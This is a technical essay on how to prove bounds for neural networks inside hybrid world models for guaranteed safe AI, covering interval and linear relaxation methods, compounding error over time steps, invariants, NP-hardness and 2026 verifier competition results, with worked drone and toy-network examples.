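# Restricting the neural networks in world models to architectures that are easy to verify

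## Neural networks inside world models that have to be verified

A world model is a mathematical model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to an AI system's actions. Engineers already use such models to prove things about aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and some AI researchers want to extend the method to AI systems in general by proving that a system does no harm within a model of the world. But most environments contain parts nobody can write down. A neural network trained on data can fill the gap, but any proof about the whole model then depends on a proof about what the network can output, and for large, flexible networks those proofs tend to give ranges much wider than the true ones. One response is to allow only networks whose outputs are easy to bound and accept the loss of accuracy.

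### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general approach. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate might prove that a bad outcome never happens, or that its probability is at most some bound. They argue that ordinary testing can find failures but can't show there are none. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users bypassed its precautions within a day.

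The proof is relative to the world model, so if the model leaves out something important, the machine can crash even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the model cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, that it overapproximate, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen even if it also allows some things that couldn't. They also want it to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, to which one can attach probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, to which one can't. In their formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution expresses the uncertainty that can be quantified, and the set allows for the rest. The proof has to hold for every distribution in the set. Since any assumption may fail in use,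 they also want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it at run time, with a backup system that takes over when observations contradict it.

It is unclear whether anyone can build such a model for an interesting environment. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write adequate models of human users, economies or ecosystems entirely by hand. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable world models among its priorities but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". One reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a fairly predictable world, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That seems right, but it only shows that a good predictor could exist, and a good predictor may be a huge network about which a verifier can prove almost nothing.

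### A drone near the ground

Take a quadrotor drone coming in to land. Textbook mechanics covers most of its motion. The exception is the last stretch, where the airflow from the rotors interacts with the ground and changes the lift. Existing formulas for this ground effect assume steady airflow, and a landing drone mostly doesn't have it. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, therefore kept the standard rigid-body equations and trained a neural network to predict only the missing force. Add wind gusts, as random draws in a computer program, and the result is a hybrid world model, one made partly of written equations or program code and partly of neural networks. Each network in it is a neural component. For vertical motion alone the model comes down to one line:

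m · (change in v per second) = T − m·g + w + F(h, v, T)

Here v is the upward speed, T the thrust, m·g the weight, w the gust the program samples at each step, and F the network's output, which depends on height h, speed and thrust.

Probabilistic programs, which Dalrymple and colleagues recommend as a format for world models, can already combine random choices, ordinary code and learned parts in this way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is paying for a more general language. Ammann, its programme director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that real systems mix "classical components with neural ones", and that expressing a network in such a language is more a practical problem than a conceptual one, since a network is just a continuous function. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes that agents learn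 verifiable models for themselves as they go. Proving anything about a model that contains a network is harder than writing the network into it, and some invented numbers show why.

Suppose the drone weighs 1 kg, a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the drone is about to touch down. The specification says it must land at no more than 0.5 m/s. Thrust and gravity alone would leave it descending at 0.35 m/s at the end of the step. The program draws the gust uniformly between 1 newton downward and 1 newton upward, which changes that speed by up to 0.1 m/s. Over all the heights the drone might be at, the network's output actually ranges from 0 to 1 newton of extra lift, which can only slow the descent. The drone therefore lands at 0.45 m/s at worst, which meets the specification for every gust the program can draw.

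The verifier, however, doesn't have the network's true range. It has to compute a *sound bound*, a range that provably contains every output the network can give for a stated set of inputs. Suppose it computes [−2, 2]. This bound is sound because it contains the true range, [0, 1], but it is 4 newtons wide and the true range is only 1. The excess, 3 newtons, is its *looseness*. The verifier must allow for 2 newtons of downward force that the network never produces. That force adds 0.2 m/s to the descent, and the landing exceeds the limit unless the gust blows upward at more than half a newton, which it does a quarter of the time. The most anyone can prove from this bound is that the chance of a hard landing is at most 75%, when the true chance is zero.

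The verifier also overestimates the *reachable set*, meaning all states a system can be in after a given time from a given set of starting states. The true touchdown speeds run from 0.15 to 0.45 m/s, and the computed ones from 0.05 to 0.65 m/s. Knowing the mass and thrust exactly doesn't fix this. When the verifier treats the terms of a sum as independent, their ranges add, so the sum's range is at least as wide as that of any one term. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing the exact reachable set is intractable for a general nonlinear system containing a neural network. Verifiers therefore compute a box that is guaranteed to contain the set. To look further ahead, they start the next step from that box, so the excess carries over into later steps.

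Even a tight bound on the network's output doesn't bound what the air will do, because the network's predictions can be wrong. The largest difference between the network's prediction and the real system over a stated region is the *model error*, and a sound overapproximation has to widen the network's output range by that much on each side. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the probabilities come from the gusts and the set from this margin. A verifier can compute a bound on the output from the network's weights, but not the model error, which has to be measured or assumed. The stability proof of Shi and colleagues, for example, assumes that the learning error is bounded.

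### Bounding one small network by hand

How does a verifier end up with [−2, 2] for something that never leaves [0, 1]? A network with one input and two units is enough to show it:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), for x in [0, 2]

ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) is the most common activation function in networks whose graphs consist of flat pieces. Up to x = 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so f(x) = x. For x > 1, f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and comes back down, and the true range is [0, 1].

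**Interval propagation** pushes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time:

- x lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2].
- x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
- −2·ReLU(x − 1) therefore lies in [−2, 0].
- Adding the two terms gives f(x) in [0 − 2, 2 + 0] = [−2, 2].

Every line is correct, but the lower end, −2, needs x = 0 in one term and x = 2 in the other. Intervals don't capture the fact that both terms depend on the same x. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a starker example, in which a network that computes −x + x, and so always outputs zero, gets the interval [−1, 1] when x runs from 0 to 1.

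**Linear relaxation** keeps the dependence on x by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. The first ReLU here needs no trapping, since its input is never negative and it simply equals x. The second is an *unstable* ReLU: its input z = x − 1 can be positive or negative, so the verifier can't tell which linear piece applies. For an input between l and u, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and its equation is u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1 that is (z + 1)/2, which equals x/2. For the lower line, any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. So

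α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2.

Now substitute into f, minding the sign. Because f subtracts the second ReLU, the lower limit on f uses the upper line:

f(x) ≥ x − 2·(x/2) = 0

and the upper limit on f uses the lower line:

f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1) = (1 − 2α)x + 2α.

With α = 0 this is f(x) ≤ x, which reaches 2 at x = 2, so the bound is [0, 2]. With α = 1/2 the x terms cancel, which leaves f(x) ≤ 1, and the bound is [0, 1], the exact range of f. Any other α gives a looser bound, because the line's largest value over [0, 2] is the larger of 2α and 2 − 2α, which is smallest when the two are equal, at α = 1/2.

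This works because the verifier combines the lines before putting in the range of x, so the two occurrences of x can cancel. In a deep network it does the same thing backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and Li and colleagues report that a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Their program applies the method to whole chains of operations, so it can handle the drone's written physics and its network together. The sines and products in the physics need relaxing too, but there are few of them.

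The slope of the lower line can change the bound without changing the relaxation error. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines this error, for an unstable ReLU, as the area between the lines and the true function. In our example that area is the same for every α, because tilting the lower line about zero adds as much area on one side as it removes on the other. Yet one slope gives a bound twice as wide as another. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the ReLU's output, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, treat the slopes as parameters for an optimizer to tune.

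**Zonotopes** reach the same answer by a different bookkeeping. A zonotope describes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]. Write x = 1 + ε₁. The first ReLU is again exactly 1 + ε₁, and the input to the second is just ε₁. Albarghouthi works out the standard rule for this very case: the second ReLU becomes 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂, where the new symbol ε₂ stands for the error of the approximation. Then

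f = 1 + ε₁ − 2(0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂) = 0.5 − 0.5ε₂,

which ranges over [0, 1]. The ε₁ terms have cancelled. The lower edge of the zonotope's parallelogram has slope one half, so this is the tuned relaxation under another name. It came out exact by luck, since the standard rule picks its slope from l and u alone, without looking at what comes afterwards.

**Branch and bound** removes the uncertainty by splitting the problem into cases, here at x = 1. On [0, 1] the second ReLU is off and f(x) = x, with range [0, 1]. On [1, 2] it is on and f(x) = 2 − x, also with range [0, 1]. The union is [0, 1], and neither case needs any relaxation. A verifier can split the input range, as Li and colleagues do, or split on the sign of a ReLU's input, as Wang and colleagues do. With a single input, the two are equivalent.

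Splitting helps some methods more than others. With plain intervals, the half [1, 2] still gives [1, 2] − 2·[0, 1] = [−1, 2], because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. Cutting [1, 2] into pieces of width d gives [−d, 1 + d] overall, so the bounds approach the true range as d shrinks but never reach it. With linear relaxation, splitting every unstable ReLU makes the answer exact. However, each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 30 unstable ReLUs could need over a billion in the worst case. Good relaxations let a verifier settle most branches early, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands at once, but how much this helps depends heavily on the network.

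### The trade

If the drone's network is f, with its output in newtons, interval propagation gives the useless 75% ceiling. Linear relaxation proves a safe landing, even with the untuned slope, because [0, 2] is loose only at its upper end and extra lift can't cause a hard landing. Looseness in a bound is a problem when it is on the side that the specification constrains.

Restricting the architecture means choosing the network with this calculation in mind. A small network has few ReLUs to split, and a piecewise-linear one becomes exactly linear once the splits are done. The designer can also cap how fast the output may change with the input (a Lipschitz bound), limit the weights and activations to a few discrete values (quantization), or require the output to move in only one direction as each input rises (monotonicity), in which case evaluating the network at two corners of a box gives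 its whole range. Each restriction makes it easier to prove things about the network but rules out some functions it could otherwise have learned. Model error and looseness in the proved bounds use up the same safety margin. The landing has half a newton to spare, so the two together, on the downward side, must fit within that. A flexible network that predicts the force of the air to within 0.1 newtons but has a proved lower limit of −2 fails, while a less accurate one that is off by 0.4 newtons but has a proved lower limit of exactly zero passes.

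## How modelling error and loose bounds add up over time

The landing took a single time step, so model error and the looseness of the bounds each counted once. A proof about a whole flight has to chain many steps, and the error and looseness from each step carry over into the next.

Let w(t) be the width of the proved range of one state variable after t steps. Bounding the network over a range of width w gives a new range of width r·w, where r is the *certified growth factor*. The verifier then adds the model error e on each side. So

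w(t+1) = r·w(t) + 2e.

Each step multiplies the starting width by r, and it does the same to every 2e added earlier. Summing the geometric series gives

w(t) = r^t·w(0) + 2e·(r^t − 1)/(r − 1).

If r is below 1, the width approaches 2e/(1 − r) as the proof covers more steps. If r is exactly 1, the width grows by 2e per step, and if r is above 1, it grows exponentially. Because r depends on where the range lies, using a constant r is safe only if it is the largest value over the whole region.

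Reinforcement learning researchers already knew the part of this formula that concerns model error. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error of a many-step prediction using the one-step error and the Lipschitz constants of the model and the real system. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a one-step error e grows to roughly e·L^H/(L − 1) after H steps, where L is the Lipschitz constant. In a safety proof, the growth factor also depends on the verifier and can be much larger.

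### Two networks over twenty steps

The factor r is the sum s + k, where s is the factor by which the network actually widens a range and k is the extra width that loose bounds add per unit of input width. The small network bounded by hand earlier turned inputs in [0, 2] into outputs in [0, 1], so s was 0.5. Interval propagation gave an output range of width 4, so k was 1.5, and the tuned linear relaxation reduced k to zero. Changing the verifier changes k but not s. Restricting the architecture is mostly an attempt to lower k in exchange for a higher e.

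The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the real system pulls states together, with s = 0.9, and both networks reproduce this. The proof starts from a range of width 0.1. A restricted network has a model error of e = 0.05 and k = 0.2, so r = 1.1. A large network is ten times as accurate, with e = 0.005, but has k = 0.6, so r = 1.5.

| Steps | Width, restricted network | Width, large network |
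|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 6.90 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 399 |

The large network is better for the first four steps and worse from the fifth. The drone's steps are 0.1 seconds long, so the change comes at just under half a second. The choice of network therefore depends on how much time the proof has to cover.

Neither network's bound is much use at twenty steps, when the true range has shrunk to about 0.012. If the specification tolerated a width of 1, the proof would hold for six steps with the restricted network and five with the large one. Making the large network perfectly accurate wouldn't add a step, since 0.1 × 1.5⁶ is already 1.14. With its looseness removed (k = 0), its proved width would stay at 0.1 forever, while the restricted network's would climb towards 1. The restricted network therefore has the tighter bound over many steps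 only because the verifier can't bound the large one tightly.

### Boxes around tilted and curved sets

With several state variables, the proved range can grow even if every function is known exactly and the true set of states is not spreading out. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) goes through a classic example in which the system rotates. When a square of states 0.1 wide turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. If that box is then turned and boxed again, and so on, the width after eight turns is 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6, while the true set is back where it started and still 0.1 wide. Numerical analysts call this the *wrapping effect*. In the terms above, s is 1 and k is about 0.41, all of it due to the shape of the box.

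Curvature causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, the states start on a flat line segment and end on the parabola y = x² for x between −1 and 1. The true set is a curve with no area, while the smallest box around it has an area of 2. Other convex shapes also include states off the curve, because any convex set containing both ends must contain the point midway between them, (0, 1). Many small boxes can follow the curve more closely, but this takes 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for 0.02.

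A system that contracts can still have computed bounds that grow exponentially. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives the example of a small digital filter whose output is 1.8 times its last value, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a nearly constant input. The true output settles near 14 because the first two terms largely cancel. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this cancellation and adds the widths of the two terms, even though one is subtracted from the other. The widths then follow the same recursion as ours, with a matrix in place of r. They grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step, while differences between actual runs shrink by a factor of 0.95. After a hundred steps the interval is about 10³³ wide.

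Bounds also loosen from layer to layer inside a network. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that interval bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if every layer only rotates its input. Adding layers therefore loosens the bounds as adding time steps does, which is one reason shallow networks are easier to bound.

One remedy is to tilt the box along with the set. This kept Zhang and Yap's cover of the rotating square at 85 boxes throughout the revolution. But in Revol's tests with 10 and 100 variables, the best-known method of this kind still diverged after a few dozen steps. Affine arithmetic, which uses shared symbols much as zonotopes do, did not diverge with 10 variables but took hundreds of times as long, and with 100 variables it eventually diverged too. The method that worked throughout computed the effect of k steps exactly and applied interval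 arithmetic only once every k steps. Revol regards this as an ad hoc trick for linear systems, but a version of it exists for networks.

### Bounding several steps together

*Unrolling* means composing several time steps into one function and bounding that function as a whole. This preserves the dependence on the starting state through the intermediate steps. Eight turns of 45 degrees compose to the identity, so the growth factor over the full revolution is 1, instead of 16 when each turn is bounded separately.

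Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, tried this on something close to a hybrid world model. One network generates the image a camera would record from a given state, a second turns the image into a steering or braking command, and written equations move the vehicle. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway, an older method bounded the command separately from the state and enclosed the result in a new box after every step. The range it proved eventually covered 661 grid cells. Analysing the networks and equations together reduced this to 383 cells when done one step at a time, and to 240 when done two steps at a time.

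Their emergency-braking example was harder. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, and simulation found crashes from 3,463 of them. Verifying one step at a time proved none of the others safe. Verifying two steps together proved 384 safe, and three steps proved 2,669, leaving 3,868 undecided. More than three steps was impractical because the composed network became too large for the verifier.

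The verifier failed completely at one step because it rounds the car's position outward to whole cells. A car that is almost stationary hardly moves in a twentieth of a second, but the rounding puts it one cell closer to the obstacle at every step until they collide. Cai and colleagues let the controller act only 5 times a second instead of 20, so less of this error accumulated over the same period. Undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, though slower reactions raised the number of crash cells by 4.4%.

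For longer horizons, a verifier can unroll the system in blocks of several steps. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, handled a 50-step car problem by bounding four blocks of ten steps and one of seven. They covered the last three steps backwards, computing every state from which the car could reach an unsafe one and checking that the forward range contained none of them. With their largest controller, the time for the safety proof fell from 2,928 seconds to 409. On an easier problem, the backward analysis added more time than it saved. The range is still enclosed in a box between blocks, so the overestimate keeps growing, though more slowly. Model error also remains, because the verifier has to treat the unknown error at each step as an extra input.

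### Proofs that need only one step

Some proofs use an *invariant*, a set of safe states where every step that starts in the set also ends in it. By induction, a system that starts in the set stays there for ever, so the verifier only has to check one step. That check covers the whole set at once, so the bound from one step never becomes the input to the next.

Take the two networks from the table and the set [−1, 1]. Their true outputs over this set stay within [−0.9, 0.9], which leaves 0.1 on each side for model error and looseness together. After model error, 0.095 is left for looseness in the large network and 0.05 in the restricted one. The verifier cuts the set into pieces of width d, and the looseness on each piece is at most k·d, where k is 0.6 for the large network and 0.2 for the restricted one. The large network, whose range grew to 399, therefore needs 13 pieces, five more than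 the restricted one. The difference multiplies with the number of variables. Cutting six variables equally finely takes 4.8 million pieces for the large network and 262,144 for the restricted one.

More splitting can tighten the bounds as far as the available compute allows, but it does not reduce model error. A restricted network with an error of 0.12 would therefore fail this check, however easy it was to bound.

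In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a network that chooses hospital doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. They note that tools which follow the system forward in time compound their errors and so can't guarantee safety for an unlimited time. They instead use a simple invariant, that the concentration stays below the toxic level. It holds if the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose never exceeds that level. A network verifier can check this condition, which concerns a single dose. They then used Rocq, a proof assistant, to show that the condition implies safety after any number of doses, assuming a simplified model that treats the body as a single compartment.

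Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this division of labour into a general method. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving things about programs that interact with differential equations. The method works as follows:

- An engineer writes down a loose control strategy that permits many actions in each state, and proves in the logic that any controller obeying it is safe for ever. The proof supplies an invariant.
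- Software converts the strategy into a formula stating which actions it permits in which states.
- A network verifier checks that, for every state in the invariant, the network's action satisfies the formula.

The last query doesn't involve time, so the safety proof for the strategy carries over to the network. The query usually contains products of variables, which most network verifiers can't handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that breaks it into linear queries and settles the remainder exactly. They tested networks that advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. With the other aircraft in level flight, they proved two of eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each and found regions of unsafe advice in the other six. Each network had 270 ReLUs, the most they had handled, so small networks still have an advantage with this method.

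In these examples the network is the controller and the physics is given by explicit equations. The same division should also work when part of the physics model is a neural network. For the drone, one would prove the landing safe for any ground-effect force within an allowed range, which could depend on height and speed. One would then run the verifier once to check whether the network's prediction plus its model error stays within that range.

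If no textbook gives an invariant, a neural network can be trained to describe one. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the state that is positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every starting state, and decreasing along the system's motion wherever it equals zero. No path can then cross from the starting states to the unsafe ones. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds sound bounds on these conditions into the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that they hold.

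Checking a certificate afterwards has also become much faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds both the function and its slope with linear relaxations, and splits the state space wherever the bounds are inconclusive. On one network with two layers of 64 units, this took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an exact solver. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds and 9,142 regions, while the exact solver timed out. However, a different problem with only two layers of 64 units needed more than three million regions, so network size evidently isn't the only thing that makes a check hard. The method also works when the dynamics are themselves a neural network, as they partly are in a hybrid world model.

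### When the system itself is unstable

Restricting a network can lower k, but it can't change how the real system behaves. Suppose real states that start a distance w apart end s·w apart, with s above 1. A network that spreads them by only r·w, with r below s, must be wrong about at least one of them by (s − r)·w/2 or more. Putting that error into the recursion gives a new width of at least r·w + (s − r)·w = s·w, so the larger e cancels the benefit of the smaller r. The result can even be worse, because e is the largest error over the whole region, and the verifier has to add it at every step even while the current range is narrow. With s = 1.3, a range of width 0.1 grows to 19 after twenty steps in the real system, so no sound proof can give a smaller width.

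The growth factor s depends on the controller as well as the system, so a good controller can bring s below 1 and make an invariant possible. Otherwise the proof can cover only a short period. Each new measurement of the state resets the width to the sensor's accuracy. In the made-up example, a measurement accurate to 0.1 every four steps would make the large network the better choice. But the verifier might have to finish a new proof between measurements, which favours a small network again.

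## What it takes to certify large, unrestricted networks

The comparison over twenty steps held the looseness of the large network's bounds fixed, but a verifier can usually tighten its bounds by computing for longer. If it can tighten them far enough, there is no need to give up accuracy by restricting the architecture. Developers can instead train whatever network fits the data best and use more compute to verify it. How well this works depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of unstable ReLUs and the size of the region the proof has to cover.

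### Exact verification is NP-complete

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that certifying ReLU networks is hard in general. Deciding whether some input satisfies a given set of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed input quickly shows whether it satisfies them, but every known algorithm for finding such an input takes exponential time in the worst case.

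The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

This is 0 when c = 1 and a = b = 0, the only choice that breaks the clause, and 1 otherwise. With n clauses, the outputs add up to n only if every clause holds. The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The function x − ReLU(2x − 1), a tent shape like that of the small network from the hand calculation, does this because it is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. (The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this step is also zero at x = 1/2, so it doesn't rule out that value, and the tent repairs the proof.) The puzzle has a solution exactly when the network can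 output n while every tent outputs zero.

This network has one hidden layer and uses only ReLUs, so even shallow, piecewise linear networks can be hard to verify in the worst case. Unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, any verifier that always finishes quickly will give loose bounds for some networks.

Worst cases are rarer than this might suggest, even among networks built from logic puzzles. The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the thirteen tools solved all 100 within time limits that averaged 100 seconds.

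### Why unstable ReLUs matter more than parameters

Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, avoids most of the 2ⁿ cases that come from splitting each of n ReLUs. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU constraints, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. This raised the size of the largest network anyone could verify from 10 or 20 hidden units to 300. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of those proofs took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks within 116 seconds each, and many in about two seconds.

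Only the unstable ReLUs add to the exponent, and their number depends on the weights, the size of the input region, and the size of the network.

One of the VNN-COMP benchmarks isolates this effect by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. To see how that can happen, suppose a unit's input z always lies between 0 and 4, so that the ReLU simply outputs z. The network could compute the same value as

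z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both of the new ReLUs are unstable. With lower lines of slope one half, a linear relaxation proves only that the result lies between z − 1 and z + 1, whereas previously it gave z exactly. On this benchmark, a baseline tool that computes bounds without splitting proved 28 of the 96 true properties. The best verifiers proved all 96, but they needed splitting.

Width can have a similar effect. The competition also includes image classifiers trained to be easy to bound. Widening one of them raised its accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also lowered the share of test images proved robust from 66.0% to 60.3% and raised the share still undecided after 1,000 seconds from 6.6% to 14.3%. For a second pair of classifiers, trained to withstand larger changes to the image, the undecided share was 1.3% at both widths.

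Some very large networks are easier to verify. The best verifier settled all 18 questions about VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, which presumably leaves most of the ReLUs stable. When a network has few inputs, the verifier can also split the input region instead of splitting on ReLUs. Several tools solved all 32 questions about a family of two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, although many of those parameters are zero.

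### The convex relaxation barrier

Tighter bounds mean fewer splits, so starting with a nearly exact relaxation would help. For a single unstable ReLU with input z and output y, the tightest convex shape around the graph is a triangle. Its top edge is the upper line from the hand calculation, and its lower edges are y = 0 and y = z.

The linear relaxations used so far replace the triangle's two lower edges with a single line. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of methods, including zonotopes and linear bound propagation, can never beat the bound obtained by using the full triangle at every ReLU and solving the resulting optimization problem exactly. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute this best case for image classifiers, measuring how far every pixel can move before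 the classification might change. The distance they could prove was only slightly larger than the one from a fast existing method, while the smallest change that an attack could find was 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true limit lies between the proven distance and the attack's, and no method in this family can locate it.

A network that computes the larger of two numbers shows what the triangle misses. Let a and b lie in [0, 1] and let

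f = b + ReLU(a − b).

The true maximum is 1. The ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle's top edge is (a − b + 1)/2, which gives f ≤ (a + b + 1)/2 and a bound of 1.5. The bound is too high because at a = b = 1 the ReLU outputs 0 but the triangle allows 0.5. Rearranging the network doesn't help. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that triangles can't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. The limit concerns functions of several inputs. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) found no such obstacle for piecewise-linear functions of one variable.

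A verifier can get past the barrier by considering a ReLU's inputs separately as well as their weighted sum. Since a is at most 1, ReLU(a − b) is at most 1 − b, so f ≤ b + (1 − b) = 1, which is exact. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a tighter relaxation like this, and its fast algorithm verified more cases than the best possible triangle method.

A verifier can also bound several ReLUs jointly. If a and b lie in [−1, 1], separate triangles allow ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) to reach 3, while the true maximum is 2. A joint constraint can impose the limit of 2 directly. But Mao and colleagues proved that multi-neuron relaxations have a barrier too. In their example, a first layer of two ReLUs can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The next layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,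 whose true minimum is 1, but the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. The error can be arbitrarily large in other networks, and it persists even if the verifier treats any fixed number of layers together. Networks with sigmoid or tanh activations have the same problem.

Splitting lets the verifier prove that the output is at least 1 in each of the four cases created by fixing the two first-layer ReLUs as on or off. Mao and colleagues also prove that a verifier needs fewer pieces with multi-neuron relaxations than with triangle relaxations. Better relaxations therefore reduce the splitting needed but don't replace it. On ACAS Xu, the baseline without splitting proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

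### How large a network verifiers could handle in 2026

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, was the strongest tool at VNN-COMP in July 2026. It combines bound propagation, branch and bound and joint constraints on several ReLUs, and switches to an exact integer-programming solver for some smaller networks. It ran on one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 answers. The table gives some of the results for alpha-beta-CROWN, with time limits averaged over each benchmark.

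| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with learned dynamics | 275 | 6 | 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 68 of 69 |
| Camera-image generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
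| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

These rates depend on which cases the benchmarks include, so they don't give the chance that a verifier will succeed on a given network. Alpha-beta-CROWN's developers proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks and left out the cases that simple bound propagation could already prove, which lowers the rates in those two rows. Other choices raise the rates. Most of the image questions cover only a tiny neighbourhood of one picture. In a benchmark for indoor robots, where alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of 100 cases, the camera moves by roughly a hundredth of a millimetre.

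The quadrotor benchmark is closest to a hybrid world model. A small ReLU network models the physics, a second network controls the vehicle, and a third computes a quantity that should decrease at every step if the vehicle is settling towards its target. The verifier has to prove this decrease for every state in a ring-shaped region. Only alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true cases, even though the combined network has just 275 parameters. For this kind of property, a network with a few hundred parameters can be harder for most verifiers than an image classifier with millions.

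Verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from alpha-beta-CROWN. The researchers would eventually like to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs seem particularly important for a safety certificate, because a single unsound bound can invalidate the whole argument.

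### Smooth activations, attention and softmax

Splitting a ReLU at zero removes its relaxation error, but no finite number of splits does this for sigmoid or tanh, because they are not linear on any interval. Over an interval of width d, the gap between a smooth curve and the straight line joining its ends is at most M·d²/8, where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on that interval. Halving the interval cuts this bound to a quarter or less, but never to zero. A verifier can therefore prove a property that holds with some margin, but it may run forever on one that only just holds.

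Transformers add another difficulty because attention, their central operation, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. It does this first to compute scores, then to multiply the weights derived from those scores by other computed quantities. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed numbers, which a linear bound handles exactly. For a product of two varying quantities with ranges of widths p and q, even the tightest convex relaxation can be off by p·q/4.

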